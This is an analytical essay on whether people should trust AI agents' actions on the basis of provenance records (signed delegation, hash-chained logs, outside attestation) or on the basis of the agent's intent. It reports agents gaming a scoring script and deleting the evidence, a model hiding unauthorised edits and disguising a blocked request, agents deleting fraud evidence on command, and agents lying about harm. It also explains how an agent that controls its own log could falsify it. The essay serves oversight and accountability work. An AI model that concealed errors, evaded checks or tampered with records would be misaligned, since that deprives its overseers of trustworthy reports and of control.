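# Provenance and Intent as Grounds for Trusting an AI Agent's Actions

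## Two questions about an agent's action

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things, with little or no approval of each step. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot mostly does harm when somebody acts on its answer. So the principal, the businesses the agent deals with and any strangers it affects all need grounds for trusting its actions. They can ask where an action came from, which is a question about provenance, or what the agent was trying to achieve, which is a question about intent.

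Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They included a system only if it could work with minimal oversight, pursue a high-level objective through several steps of its own, change things in its environment, and handle under-specified instructions. Much of the difficulty in trusting agents comes from the last property, because when an instruction leaves choices open, the agent makes them and the principal sees them only afterwards, if at all.

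The word "principal" comes from law. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the standard American definition of agency as a relationship of special loyalty in which one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software does not give legal consent, so an AI agent and its principal have only part of that relationship.

### A deleted log

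In a hypothetical case, an administrator asks an agent to free disk space on a server that is nearly full, and gives it permission to delete old logs. The agent lists the largest files, picks a 40-gigabyte log and deletes it, and the server recovers. But the log also showed that two days earlier the agent had mistakenly overwritten a table of customer data, which it never reported. The administrator learns of this only because a backup kept a copy of the log.

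Suppose the company keeps excellent records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that an action record link the initiating request, the scope of permission, the relevant policy, the command, the data it touched and the time, along with any checks or escalation. Something other than the agent must also keep such a record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers a record complete if it includes every event of the kind and period it covers, and warns that by default there is no independent record to check an agent's own log against. In one of its worked examples, the agent's log lists three emails, but a gateway (a checkpoint that every outgoing message must pass through) shows four. So suppose the company also has a gateway for file operations.

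The administrator can now establish who authorised the deletion, which system carried it out and what was deleted. *Auditable Agents* (2026) defines a defensible audit verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c its context, ν the finding of "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, r the component or chain of components responsible, and σ the guarantee against tampering with the record. For the deleted log, every slot has an entry, and ν is "comply". No slot records the agent's purpose. A policy could mention purpose, say by forbidding deletions meant to conceal a fault, but then ν can't be filled in until somebody finds out why the agent deleted the log.

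The agent's reason for choosing the log is still unknown. It may have chosen the log because it was the largest file it had permission to remove, or because of what the log contained, with the request for disk space as an excuse. The command, file, permission and timestamp would be identical in either case.

An action's provenance is its traceable origin, meaning which system took the action, on whose authority and from what inputs. The term already had a technical meaning for data. *PROV-DM*, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which others can use to judge the thing's quality, reliability or trustworthiness.

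Intent is the outcome that the agent chose the action to bring about. If the agent deleted the log to free disk space, the lost evidence is a side effect, whereas if it meant to destroy the evidence, the free space is the side effect. A rough test is to ask whether the agent would have chosen differently if one fact had been different. Would it still have picked this log if the log had held nothing about the error? Would it have found another reason to delete the log if the disk had been half empty? The agent may have had both aims, in which case the answers are a matter of degree. Formal definitions of intention make such tests exact.

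None of this requires an agent to have a mind like a person's. Staufer and colleagues use words such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, and state that they do not attribute human-like intentionality to the systems they describe. "Intent" can likewise be shorthand for whatever would have changed the agent's choice.

Real cases come close to the invented one. *Misalignment Bounty* (2025), a collection of agent misbehaviour gathered by open call, includes an agent asked to consolidate some log files. A checking script awarded two points for a file in a certain place and eight for a second file pointing to it. The agent made the pointer file by hand, although the script would create one only for a user named "JOHN", and deleted it just before finishing. The write-up describes the deletion as hiding evidence. That is plausible, because the agent had already gamed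 the score. But programmers also delete temporary files when they finish a job, with the same command.

A case from August 2026 showed the opposite mismatch. The developer Sebastien Guillemot had asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for a script to clear out the temporary files that other agents left behind. According to Guillemot (2026), in *Bad news*, the agent started an unrequested safety review of its own design. The review set off a safety classifier twice, which switched the work to an older model, Opus 4.8. That model found that a link inside the temporary folder might lead the script to delete files elsewhere, so it wrote a "safe" deletion tool. To prove that the tool would refuse to delete Guillemot's home folder, the model ran it on that folder, and the tool carried out the deletion. About 700 gigabytes were lost, and the junk files were still there, according to Habbe (2026),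 in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* included a week's work among the losses. Anyone reading only the list of commands would see an agent ordering the deletion of its user's files, although by Guillemot's account it was trying to protect them.

OpenAI had met a similar problem a month earlier. Thibault Sottiaux, who works on its coding agent Codex, looked into a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, and Willison (2026) reproduces his statement. Most often, the user had given the agent full access with no sandbox (a restricted area that limits what it can touch), and the model had tried to redefine the variable that holds the home folder's location. Then, Sottiaux wrote, it "makes an honest mistake" and deletes the home folder. Settings and commands are enough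 to check the first two findings, but "honest" is a judgement about the model's aim. That judgement is probably right, since the same slip kept recurring and the model had nothing obvious to gain by it, but it is an inference from the record.

A fuller record would narrow the gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, including the plans it rejected and the influence of what it had read. If the agent in the running example had written "this file also contains the entry about the customer table" just before deleting it, that would strongly support the guilty story. If it had written only "largest file, delete", that would support the innocent story less strongly, because an agent with something to hide could write that too.

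Written reasoning can also be too brief to show why an agent acted. In the test behind *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive tells an agent to delete messages that are evidence of fraud and violence. The paper sorts the agents that comply into two classes. "Explicit" ones plainly reason about the evidence and put the executive's orders first. "Implicit" ones delete the messages with minimal reflection, which leaves an investigator almost no evidence of their reasons.

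Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model, describes rare cases, fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, in which early versions took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed and then tried to conceal them. In one, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the edits would not appear in the change history. Its outputs and written reasoning did not make clear whether it was aware of deceiving anyone. The researchers therefore examined its activations, which are numbers that a neural network computes internally and that action logs do not record. They found patterns there that they associate with concealment and avoiding suspicion.

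### What the trust is for

How much the gap matters depends on the decision. Someone may rely on trust in an agent to decide whether to let it act, whether to stop it midway, or whom to hold responsible afterwards.

The first question is whether to permit the action. Provenance helps here because a service can check which agent is asking and, separately, use signed delegation to check on whose authority. But Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service learns "remarkably little" about whether to allow a request from knowing which software is making it. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) draws the same distinction between knowing who is asking and knowing whether to grant access. Since there is no action yet to explain, the question about intent is one of disposition. The administrator wants to know what the agent tends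 to aim at when an instruction leaves it room to choose.

The principal could instead approve every step, but people tire of that. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note that users facing frequent prompts often approve everything blindly. Even careful users have trouble, because a prompt shows the command but not what it will do to their files.

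Stopping an agent midway is harder, because there is little time and the evidence is incomplete. Suppose the administrator sees the agent deleting the log. If the agent is trying to free disk space, it will stop once there is enough, but if it is trying to hide the error, it may delete the backup next. Knowing its intent would be most useful at this moment, because the next step depends on it, but nobody can investigate intent properly in the time available. Provenance provides a cruder but faster test, which is whether the next command falls within the permission. When an automatic check stopped one early version of Mythos Preview from launching a process with elevated permissions, the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate and then tried to disguise the same request. A further check blocked that attempt too, and neither block required a finding about what the model wanted.

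After the action, there is time to investigate, starting with attribution, which means assigning the action to the system, person or organisation that must answer for it. Flanagan gives the example of an agent that books a trip over budget. Provenance helps decide who bears the cost because it covers which parties took part, what authority each had and what each did. The agent's reason for deleting the log hardly matters if the only issue is who pays to restore the customer table.

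An agent's reason for acting matters a great deal for blame, which in criminal law depends on mens rea, the state of mind that a crime requires besides the act. It also affects how to fix the problem. An agent that deleted a log because of its size needs a rule about which logs to keep, while one that deleted it to hide an error should probably not be running at all. Zhong and colleagues made similar distinctions when they sorted their reports by cause. They found 76 in which the model pursued the wrong goal, 50 in which it took the right task too far and 27 in which it used a tool incorrectly, with some reports counted more than once. In one of the tool errors, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" erased the user's home folder, because "~" also stands for that folder.

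Asking an agent for its reasons is an unreliable way to establish its intent. In the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, apologised in 21% and, in the researchers' word, "lied" in 11%. Saying that an agent lied is itself a finding about intent, which the researchers had to infer from the reports.

### Trust and reliance

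Philosophers usually distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that trust differs in being reliance on another's good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier wrote that those who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* observes that most later writers kept "betrayed" and forgot "let down", which arguably fits software better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry sets out objections that good will is neither necessary for trust (people trust strangers without presuming it) nor sufficient. It also describes a rival family of views, on which trusting someone is just judging that the risk of relying on them is low. Engineers who call an agent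 trusted mostly seem to mean something like that.

For reliance, provenance provides the track record of an identifiable system and someone to turn to when the system fails. Intent provides a basis for prediction in situations the track record doesn't cover. For trust in Baier's sense, intent is central, if an agent can have anything close enough to good will. Those who doubt that it can may still trust the people who built or deployed the agent. Provenance matters here too, because good will does not excuse exceeding one's brief. Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. However kindly meant, this is untrustworthy conduct in a babysitter, and recognizing that requires knowing what the parents had entrusted. Relying on records can be in tension with trust, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that,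 perhaps past some threshold, the more one person monitors and constrains another, the less they trust them. A principal with a perfect gateway may have little need to trust the agent.

### Four positions

Some people would judge an agent's action by its record. They accept an action if others can trace it to a known system acting within authority that an identifiable principal gave it, and by that standard the deletion of the log was acceptable. Others would judge the agent's aim. They think authority is not enough, because an agent with bad aims can do harm within its permissions, and they expect one with good aims to behave well even where no rule exists. A third group, following the model of criminal law, requires both a clean record and a good aim. A fourth would judge the conduct itself, by what the agent did and what it put at risk. On this view, destroying the only working copy of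 a log without asking was wrong, whatever the agent's aim and whoever had authorised it.

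## The case for trusting the record of where an action came from

People can check provenance without trusting the agent. In the running example, the administrator may never learn why the agent deleted the log, but can still check whether the signature on the deletion request is valid, because its validity doesn't depend on the agent's motives. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares identifiers for agents to aircraft tail numbers, which lead investigators to a particular plane's maintenance and incident history and work even though a plane has no motives to examine.

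South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that an agent's permissions limit the harm it can do even if an attacker has tricked it or it is misaligned (pursuing aims that its principal does not share). The principal can set these permissions before the agent starts and withdraw them if something goes wrong. Developers can train an agent to have good aims, but they cannot similarly switch off a bad aim in the middle of a job.

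A record also leads to somebody who can answer for the action. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose a unique identifier that can link an action to the agent's user, its developer and its deployer (the company that runs it). They imagine an agent that makes recommendations across many websites and malfunctions, spamming forums and overloading services. Each service can revoke the access key it issued, but that doesn't stop the agent from going elsewhere. If the agent presented the same identifier everywhere, the complaints would reach its deployer, which could see that they all concerned one agent and shut it down. This assumes that the deployer responds to complaints, which Chan and colleagues admit it might not.

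### One deletion from start to finish

South and colleagues build on two standards that many websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give an application limited access to an account without handing over a password, and OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the user is. Both use tokens, short pieces of data that software presents as credentials. The issuer signs a token with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing a single character of the token makes the check fail. Suppose the company in the example uses this design.

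The administrator first signs in to the company's identity provider, the service that manages its accounts, and receives a user ID token, which proves that someone in control of the administrator's account signed in. The administrator then registers the agent, which gets its own ID token. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards institute, explains why the agent needs one. People often give agents their own passwords, and services then struggle to tell the agent from the user. If the administrator did this, the company's records would show the administrator deleting the log. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, likewise recommends that agents stop impersonating their users and instead prove that they are acting on a user's behalf.

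Next, the administrator grants the authority by signing a delegation token. It contains a hash of each of the two ID tokens (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes), the scope of the permission, an expiry time and an address where services can check whether the administrator has revoked it. A valid delegation token proves that the holder of the administrator's key gave this agent this much authority for this long. The token may also include a summary of the agent's goal, but this is the principal's description of the task, written beforehand, so it isn't evidence of what the agent later aimed to do.

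Writing the scope is harder than signing it. "Free some disk space by deleting old logs" describes a task, but a file service is much better at enforcing rules about resources, such as "may delete files in the log folder that nothing has changed for 24 hours". South and colleagues suggest that a language model draft such rules from the user's instructions and that the user then correct and approve them. The 24-hour rule permits the deletion in the example, but a 30-day rule would have prevented it, whether the agent was hiding its error or just looking for a big file. A rule protecting logs of the agent's own activity would also have prevented it, and omitting that rule was arguably the administrator's real mistake.

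The agent now asks the file service to delete the log. The delegation token isn't enough because, as NIST points out, anyone who obtains an ordinary "bearer" token can use it. The agent's software therefore also signs the request with its own private key. Under one standard for this, HTTP Message Signatures, the signature covers only the parts of a request that the sender lists. In an example from the security vendor CHEQ, it covers the website's address and the location of the sender's public key, but not the page requested. That would show whose agent was calling, but to prove that the agent asked to delete this particular file, the signature must also cover the command and the file name. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, proposes signing every operation separately, with a timestamp and a number used only once, so that nobody can copy a valid request and send it again.

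The signature proves that the holder of the agent's key sent the request, but not that the expected model was running. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) note in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE, a common standard for identifying running software, verifies the machine or container a program runs in, not the model inside it. Somebody could also have stolen the key, a risk that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises for agent IDs generally. If the agent is acting on a prompt injection (instructions hidden in something it read), every signature will still be valid.

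Before deleting anything, the file service checks both ID tokens, the administrator's signature, the expiry time and the revocation address. It also checks that the key behind the request belongs to the agent named in the delegation token, and that the rule covers the file. Ordinary software can do all this without judging the agent's character. If every check passes, the request was within the agent's authority at that moment, so the service deletes the log and writes an entry in its own record.

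Each entry in that record has a hash that also depends on the entry before it:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, H is the hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. If somebody alters entry 50, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who has kept a copy of a later hash can detect the change. For the deleted log, the full record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Contents |
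|---|---|
| User | The administrator's account and the time of sign-in |
| Agent | The identifier of this running copy of the agent |
| Grant | May delete files in the log folder that nothing has changed for 24 hours; valid for two hours; administrator's signature |
| Request | Delete one named file; time; single-use number; signature from the agent's key |
| Decision | Permitted, with the rule that applied |
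| Result | 40 gigabytes freed; hash of the deleted file's contents |
| Link | Hash of the previous entry |

The hash of the file's contents would be especially useful. If the backup copy has the same hash, the administrator can prove that its contents match those of the file the agent deleted, including the entry about the customer table.

### Who keeps the record

An agent could sign its own log in the same way. The signature would prove that the log came from the holder of the agent's key and that nobody had changed it since. But the agent could have left out the deletion, or described it as moving a file, before signing the log. Hash-chaining doesn't help much, because an agent that controls the whole log can change entry 50 and recompute every later hash before anyone else has seen one. Sharif adds that an operator could modify its agent to write whatever entries suited the operator.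 The remedy is to chain the entries and anchor them externally, for instance by regularly depositing the latest hash with an outsider.

An attestation is a signed statement of what a system is or did, made by a party the agent does not control. The file service's entry is an attestation. The service carried out the deletion, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account, and the agent doesn't have the service's signing key. The email gateway in the earlier example was useful for the same reason.

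A party can be outside the agent's control and still have an interest in the outcome. If one company runs both the agent and the file service, it can rewrite both records. A customer whose data the agent had overwritten would have good reason to want the hashes stored outside that company. Chan and colleagues write that before relying on an agent's ID, someone must establish that nobody altered it in transit, that the claimed author wrote it, and that it belongs to this agent rather than another one using a copy. Existing cryptography can help with all three, but the recipient must also trust the author, and cryptography can't provide that trust.

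Even a trustworthy author can be wrong or out of date. Chan and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which by April 2024 had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. An ID that linked to that card would have been genuine but would still have misled people. They also worry that an attacker's agent could pass itself off as somebody else's, leaving an innocent user accused of a cyberattack, perhaps without the money or expertise to show that the ID system had failed. They therefore advise against treating IDs as conclusive evidence.

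In the running example, the file that the agent deleted was itself a record of what the agent had done. If the company had chained that log and stored its hashes elsewhere, investigators could prove that the log had existed and was now missing, but they couldn't recover the entry about the customer table from a hash. That entry survived only in the backup. So a company that trusts its agents based on their records needs to keep copies where the agents can't delete them.

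### Agents that delegate to other agents

Authority can also pass through several agents. Suppose the administrator's agent asks an agent at a cloud storage company to free the space, and that agent passes the job to a third, which deletes the log. The grants of authority from the administrator to the third agent form a delegation chain. Whoever receives the last request has to work out whether its authority goes back to the administrator and whether that authority has grown along the way.

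OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, but in *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found no verification standard in use for chains of several steps. No agent in a chain should pass on more authority than it received. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, requires this at every step, but the rule is harder to enforce between companies. According to Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, the existing mechanisms assume a single trust domain, such as one company's own systems, and only a few steps. If the storage company has no permission that exactly matches the administrator's "old logs", somebody has to translate it, and the translation may allow more than the original did.

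Criminals could also use long chains deliberately. Chan and colleagues describe a user whose agent creates sub-agents, possibly at several different deployers, to make scam phone calls. If each sub-agent's ID links to its parent's, the police can work back from the phone company's records to the original agent and its user. Without IDs, they could still ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' addresses, so Chan and colleagues conservatively count the benefit of IDs as saved time rather than a new ability. A user can break the link by manually copying the text of one agent's session into a new one.

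Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, proposes a single token that travels with the job. The initials stand for Human Delegation Provenance. The token begins with the person who gave the authority, a plain-language statement of what they authorised, and limits such as the maximum number of delegations. The issuer signs this part. Each agent that passes the job on then adds a "hop", containing its identifier, the time and a summary of the action. If s₀ is the first signature, the signature on hop n covers

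[s₀, hop₁, …, hopₙ₋₁, hopₙ]

where the earlier hops include their own signatures. Changing an early hop therefore invalidates every later one. The recipient checks the version, the expiry time, the first signature, the numbering of the hops, each hop's signature, the length of the chain and the session that the token belongs to. For all this it needs only the issuer's public key, the session's identifier and the time, so it can verify the token offline.

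The protocol's keys are its weak point. Version 0.1 uses the issuer's key for every signature, and Dalugoda plans separate keys for a later version. If the agents all hold the issuer's key, any of them can forge another's hop, or even the administrator's grant. If only the issuer holds it, the hops amount to the issuer's account of what the agents reported. Somebody could also cut off the last hop, and the shorter chain would still pass every check, because no later signature depends on the missing one. Dalugoda also acknowledges that the protocol can't detect a misleading summary in a genuine hop. The third agent could write "removed old log to free space", and the signature would be valid whatever the agent had been doing.

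Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, want investigators to be able to establish after an incident which company released a given output, and whether the company above it in the chain had authorised the job. To show who released the output, the deployer's own software signs a hash of whatever the agent produces. The agent neither holds the key nor fills in the signed fields, so the signature is an attestation in the full sense.

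Liu and Yu compared three designs for the chain. In two of them, only the company that receives a job signs the link to the company that gave it. An attacker who steals the receiving company's key can then forge a link to any other company whose records are visible. In the third design both companies sign, and the verifier rejected the forged link because one signature was missing. The extra security adds little time. In a live test with a language model, all 30 tasks passed verification and took 813 milliseconds on average, against 771 without the evidence. The design still fails if an attacker steals both keys. It also depends on deployers' software signing faithfully, and on a register that admits only approved companies.

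In a dispute between companies, Liu and Yu's double signature is the better evidence. Unless someone has stolen the key of the company that gave the job, that company can't disown a link it signed, and the company that received the job can't invent one. But their design leaves other systems to record what a person originally authorised, while HDP records this at the front of the token. A storage company facing an angry administrator would want both, though neither could settle whether deleting this log was a sensible reading of the administrator's instruction.

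### How far companies and standards bodies have got

Few of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index offered websites even the first link in such a chain. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven agents published stable software names and internet addresses that websites could check. Six used the name of an ordinary browser and home or local internet connections, so that their traffic looked human. Some of this is a commercial dispute. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that its assistants "work just like a human assistant" and needn't follow websites' instructions to bots.

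Request signing has spread since then. CHEQ reports that Shopify began signing in May 2026 and Google in June. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for AGI Agent* lists a directory of signing keys for another agent, which makes purchases for its users. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), written by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, proposed the method they use. In August 2026 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, replaced that proposal with its own draft.

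Practice inside companies looks worse. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys, while 21.9% give agents their own identities. With a shared key, the record of the deleted log couldn't show which agent had made the request. In April 2026, Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, no message signing and no protection against repeated requests.

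Most of the IETF's work on agents is still drafts and discussion. Its OAuth working group held a series of online meetings in September to examine whether its old assumptions still fit, with more planned for October. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that discussing a proposal there does not mean accepting it. By early December, a working group had adopted a draft on identity management for AI, known as AIMS. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, reports that there were also two unrelated proposals named AAuth.

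Auditing is further behind. In May, Kühlewind requested an IETF session on auditing because agents increasingly act for users across several services and organisations (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF declined the request in July but held a session at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda covered privacy, the difference between logging and auditing, and a draft charter for a possible working group. The architecture under discussion is still Kühlewind and Birkholz's own proposal (*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, 2026). It would let investigators reconstruct the whole path from a user's request to its execution.

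The American effort is at a similar stage. In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked questions as basic as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In August, NIST was still planning its practical guidance, though it stressed that companies could already use short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens.

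The European Union has gone further and made logging a legal duty. Article 12 of its AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that tidies a company's disks would probably not count as high-risk. Article 12 also doesn't require signatures or an outside keeper, so a compliant log could still have the weaknesses of a self-kept one. Sharif also points out that current logs do not distinguish an agent's actions from those of the user it acts for.

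### The privacy objection

A record that traces an agent can also trace its user, and in more detail than web tracking does now. Flanagan contrasts learning that somebody visited several airline websites with learning that they told an agent to find a flight that suited a medical condition, cost less than a certain amount, and got them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of that information, but companies that received the same identifier, or enough matching details, could piece it together.

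Chan and colleagues add that timestamps and activity records may identify a person even if the ID contains no name. If a deployer keeps a list matching IDs to accounts, hackers can steal it and governments can demand it. Services might also rank users by their agents' histories and unfairly turn some away.

Defenders of provenance can reply that proving authority doesn't require naming anyone. Flanagan accepts this herself. A ticket seller needs to know that an agent may spend up to £80, but not who set the limit or why. South and colleagues suggest credentials that let an agent disclose only the facts a particular service needs, with separate credentials for a user's work and private life. Chan and colleagues would attach users' identities only where the stakes are high, such as when an agent deals with critical infrastructure. They would also let agents without IDs keep using services,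 perhaps with restrictions, and would require IDs mainly for actions such as making large payments and contacting people.

This reply addresses the privacy risk from the ticket seller better than the risk from whoever keeps the records. If a user is to answer for what an agent did, someone must be able to link the agent to the user, and a court can order that party to reveal the link or a hacker can steal it. Protecting privacy also conflicts directly with one of the benefits claimed for IDs. The malfunctioning agent that spammed forums was easy to stop because every service had received the same identifier, and a shared identifier also lets services combine what they know about the agent's user. Giving each service a different identifier would prevent that, but then only the deployer could tell that the complaints concerned a single agent.

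HDP has a similar conflict. An agent can remove the user's details before passing the token on, but doing so invalidates the first signature, so the next recipient can't check the authority at all. Selective disclosure avoids this problem, although South and colleagues note that credentials using it would need more work to match existing systems at tasks like revocation.

How much privacy to give up for a good record depends on whose actions it covers. An administrator has little reason to object to having their name beside a deletion on a company server. Someone who uses an agent to manage an illness or look for another job could lose a great deal if the record leaked, and most of the actions it would help trace affect nobody else.

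## The case for trusting what the agent was aiming at

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), defines an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He has since called this property "intent alignment", for instance on the podcast AXRP (2021). It concerns an AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Suppose an AI thinks its operator likes apples and goes to buy some, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the AI as aligned because it was trying to get what the operator wanted. Teaching it about the operator's tastes would make it a better assistant but would not make it more aligned.

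The same distinction separates the two stories about the deleted log. Deleting it to free disk space was at worst an honest mistake, while deleting it to hide an error would have shown a bad aim even if the log had been worthless. Christiano adds that an aligned AI decides whether to ask a question by weighing how much the decision matters to the operator, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. It can misjudge these too, so an agent's failure to ask doesn't prove a bad aim.

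Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. Developers can't simply infer an AI's motives from the objective they trained it on. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise it.

### Identical records, different next steps

Suppose two agents have deleted the log and left identical records, one to free space and the other to hide its error. They would probably part ways soon afterwards:

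| Next situation | Agent trying to free space | Agent trying to hide the error |
|---|---|---|
| The disk has plenty of room | Leaves the logs alone | Deletes any log that mentions the error |
| A bigger old log turns up | Deletes the bigger one | Deletes the one that mentions the error |
| A backup holds a copy of the log | Ignores the copy | Tries to delete the copy |
| The administrator forbids deleting logs | Looks for other files to remove | Looks for another way to get rid of the entry |

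Somebody who knew the agent's aim could fill in most of this table without having seen the agent in any of these situations.

An agent's aims also affect how strongly a good track record supports trusting it. An honest agent makes mistakes, but it is no more likely to make them where nobody is looking. The administrator can therefore estimate how often it goes wrong from a sample of its work and fix the causes. An agent that is hiding something has a reason to behave well when someone might check and to do harm where few records are kept. A hundred clean audits would be good evidence of how an honest agent will do its next job, but much weaker evidence if the agent is hiding something. So even someone who prefers to rely on records needs some view of the agent's aims to interpret them.

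Researchers have produced this sort of divergence in simple systems. In the video game CoinRun, the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin, which by default is at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on default levels learned to reach the coin reliably, but when Langosco di Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Agents trained with the coin in many different places did go for the coin. On default levels, both kinds of agent run to the end and collect the coin, so you couldn't tell them apart by their successes there.

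But an agent's aims predict its behaviour only in combination with its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Everybody knows it aims to maximise patients' average score on an outcome scored 0 or 1 for each patient. They describe two sets of beliefs that the AI could hold about how treatment and blood pressure affect the outcome. Both sets fit all the AI's experience and imply an average of 0.4 for the first treatment and 0.6 for the second, so it chooses the second treatment either way.

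Then the patients start taking another drug, which fixes their blood pressure. The second treatment is now better by 0.8 to 0.2 on one set of beliefs, but the first is better by 0.8 to 0.4 on the other. Even someone who knew the AI's aim couldn't tell from its earlier choices which treatment it would now pick. Those choices do narrow the AI's expected advantage from the second treatment to between −0.4 and 0.8, compared with −1 to 1 without any data. Bellot and colleagues prove that in other cases observers can rule out a decision completely, which is easier if the new situation was already common in the data.

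The administrator therefore needs more than good aims from the agent. An agent that wants to help but believes nobody reads old logs will keep deleting them.

### When does an agent intend an outcome?

The rough counterfactual test of intent is whether the agent would have chosen differently if one fact had been different. Making this test exact is harder than it looks. In a simple version, an agent intended an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome.

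*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) shows why this simple test fails. In its example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him, so he would still plant the bomb to kill one of them if the other were going to die anyway. The test therefore implies that he intended neither death, which is absurd.

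Their solution is to test sets of outcomes. An agent that does a intends to affect an outcome O if some set O′ that includes O meets two conditions:

1. EU(a) ≤ EU(a′ with O′ fixed as a would have left it), for some alternative action a′
2. No smaller set drawn from O′ meets condition 1

EU is expected utility, the average value the agent places on the results, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The first condition means that if the agent could have everything in O′ anyway, it would have no further need to do a. The second excludes side effects. If one death would happen anyway, Louis would still gain from planting the bomb (100 against 50, ignoring the risk of jail), but if both would happen anyway, he would gain nothing (100 against 100). O′ therefore contains both deaths, so he intended both.

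*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition. Informally, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. The paper too then tests minimal sets of outcomes.

To apply these definitions to the deleted log, suppose the agent assigns a value of 2 to free space, 6 to hiding the error, and −3 to deleting a log itself, perhaps because it might get caught. The alternative is to keep the log.

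| What would happen anyway | Value of deleting | Value of keeping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 + 6 − 3 = 5 | 0 | Delete |
| The error stays hidden | 5 | 6 | Keep |
| The space becomes free | 5 | 2 | Delete |
| Both | 5 | 8 | Keep |

If the error will stay hidden anyway, the agent keeps the log, by 6 to 5. If the space will become free anyway, it still deletes the log, by 5 to 2. The set containing only the hidden error therefore meets condition 1. Its only smaller subset is the empty set, which fails because with nothing guaranteed the agent deletes the log, by 5 to 0. So the agent intended to hide the error. Free space fails by itself, and although it passes together with the hidden error, that pair isn't minimal because the hidden error is enough. On both papers' definitions, the free space was a side effect.

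Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also distinguish intending to affect something from intending a particular result. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the operation fails. They therefore require the intended result to be the best one the agent thought possible. This requirement makes no difference in the log example, because the agent expects only one result from deleting the log.

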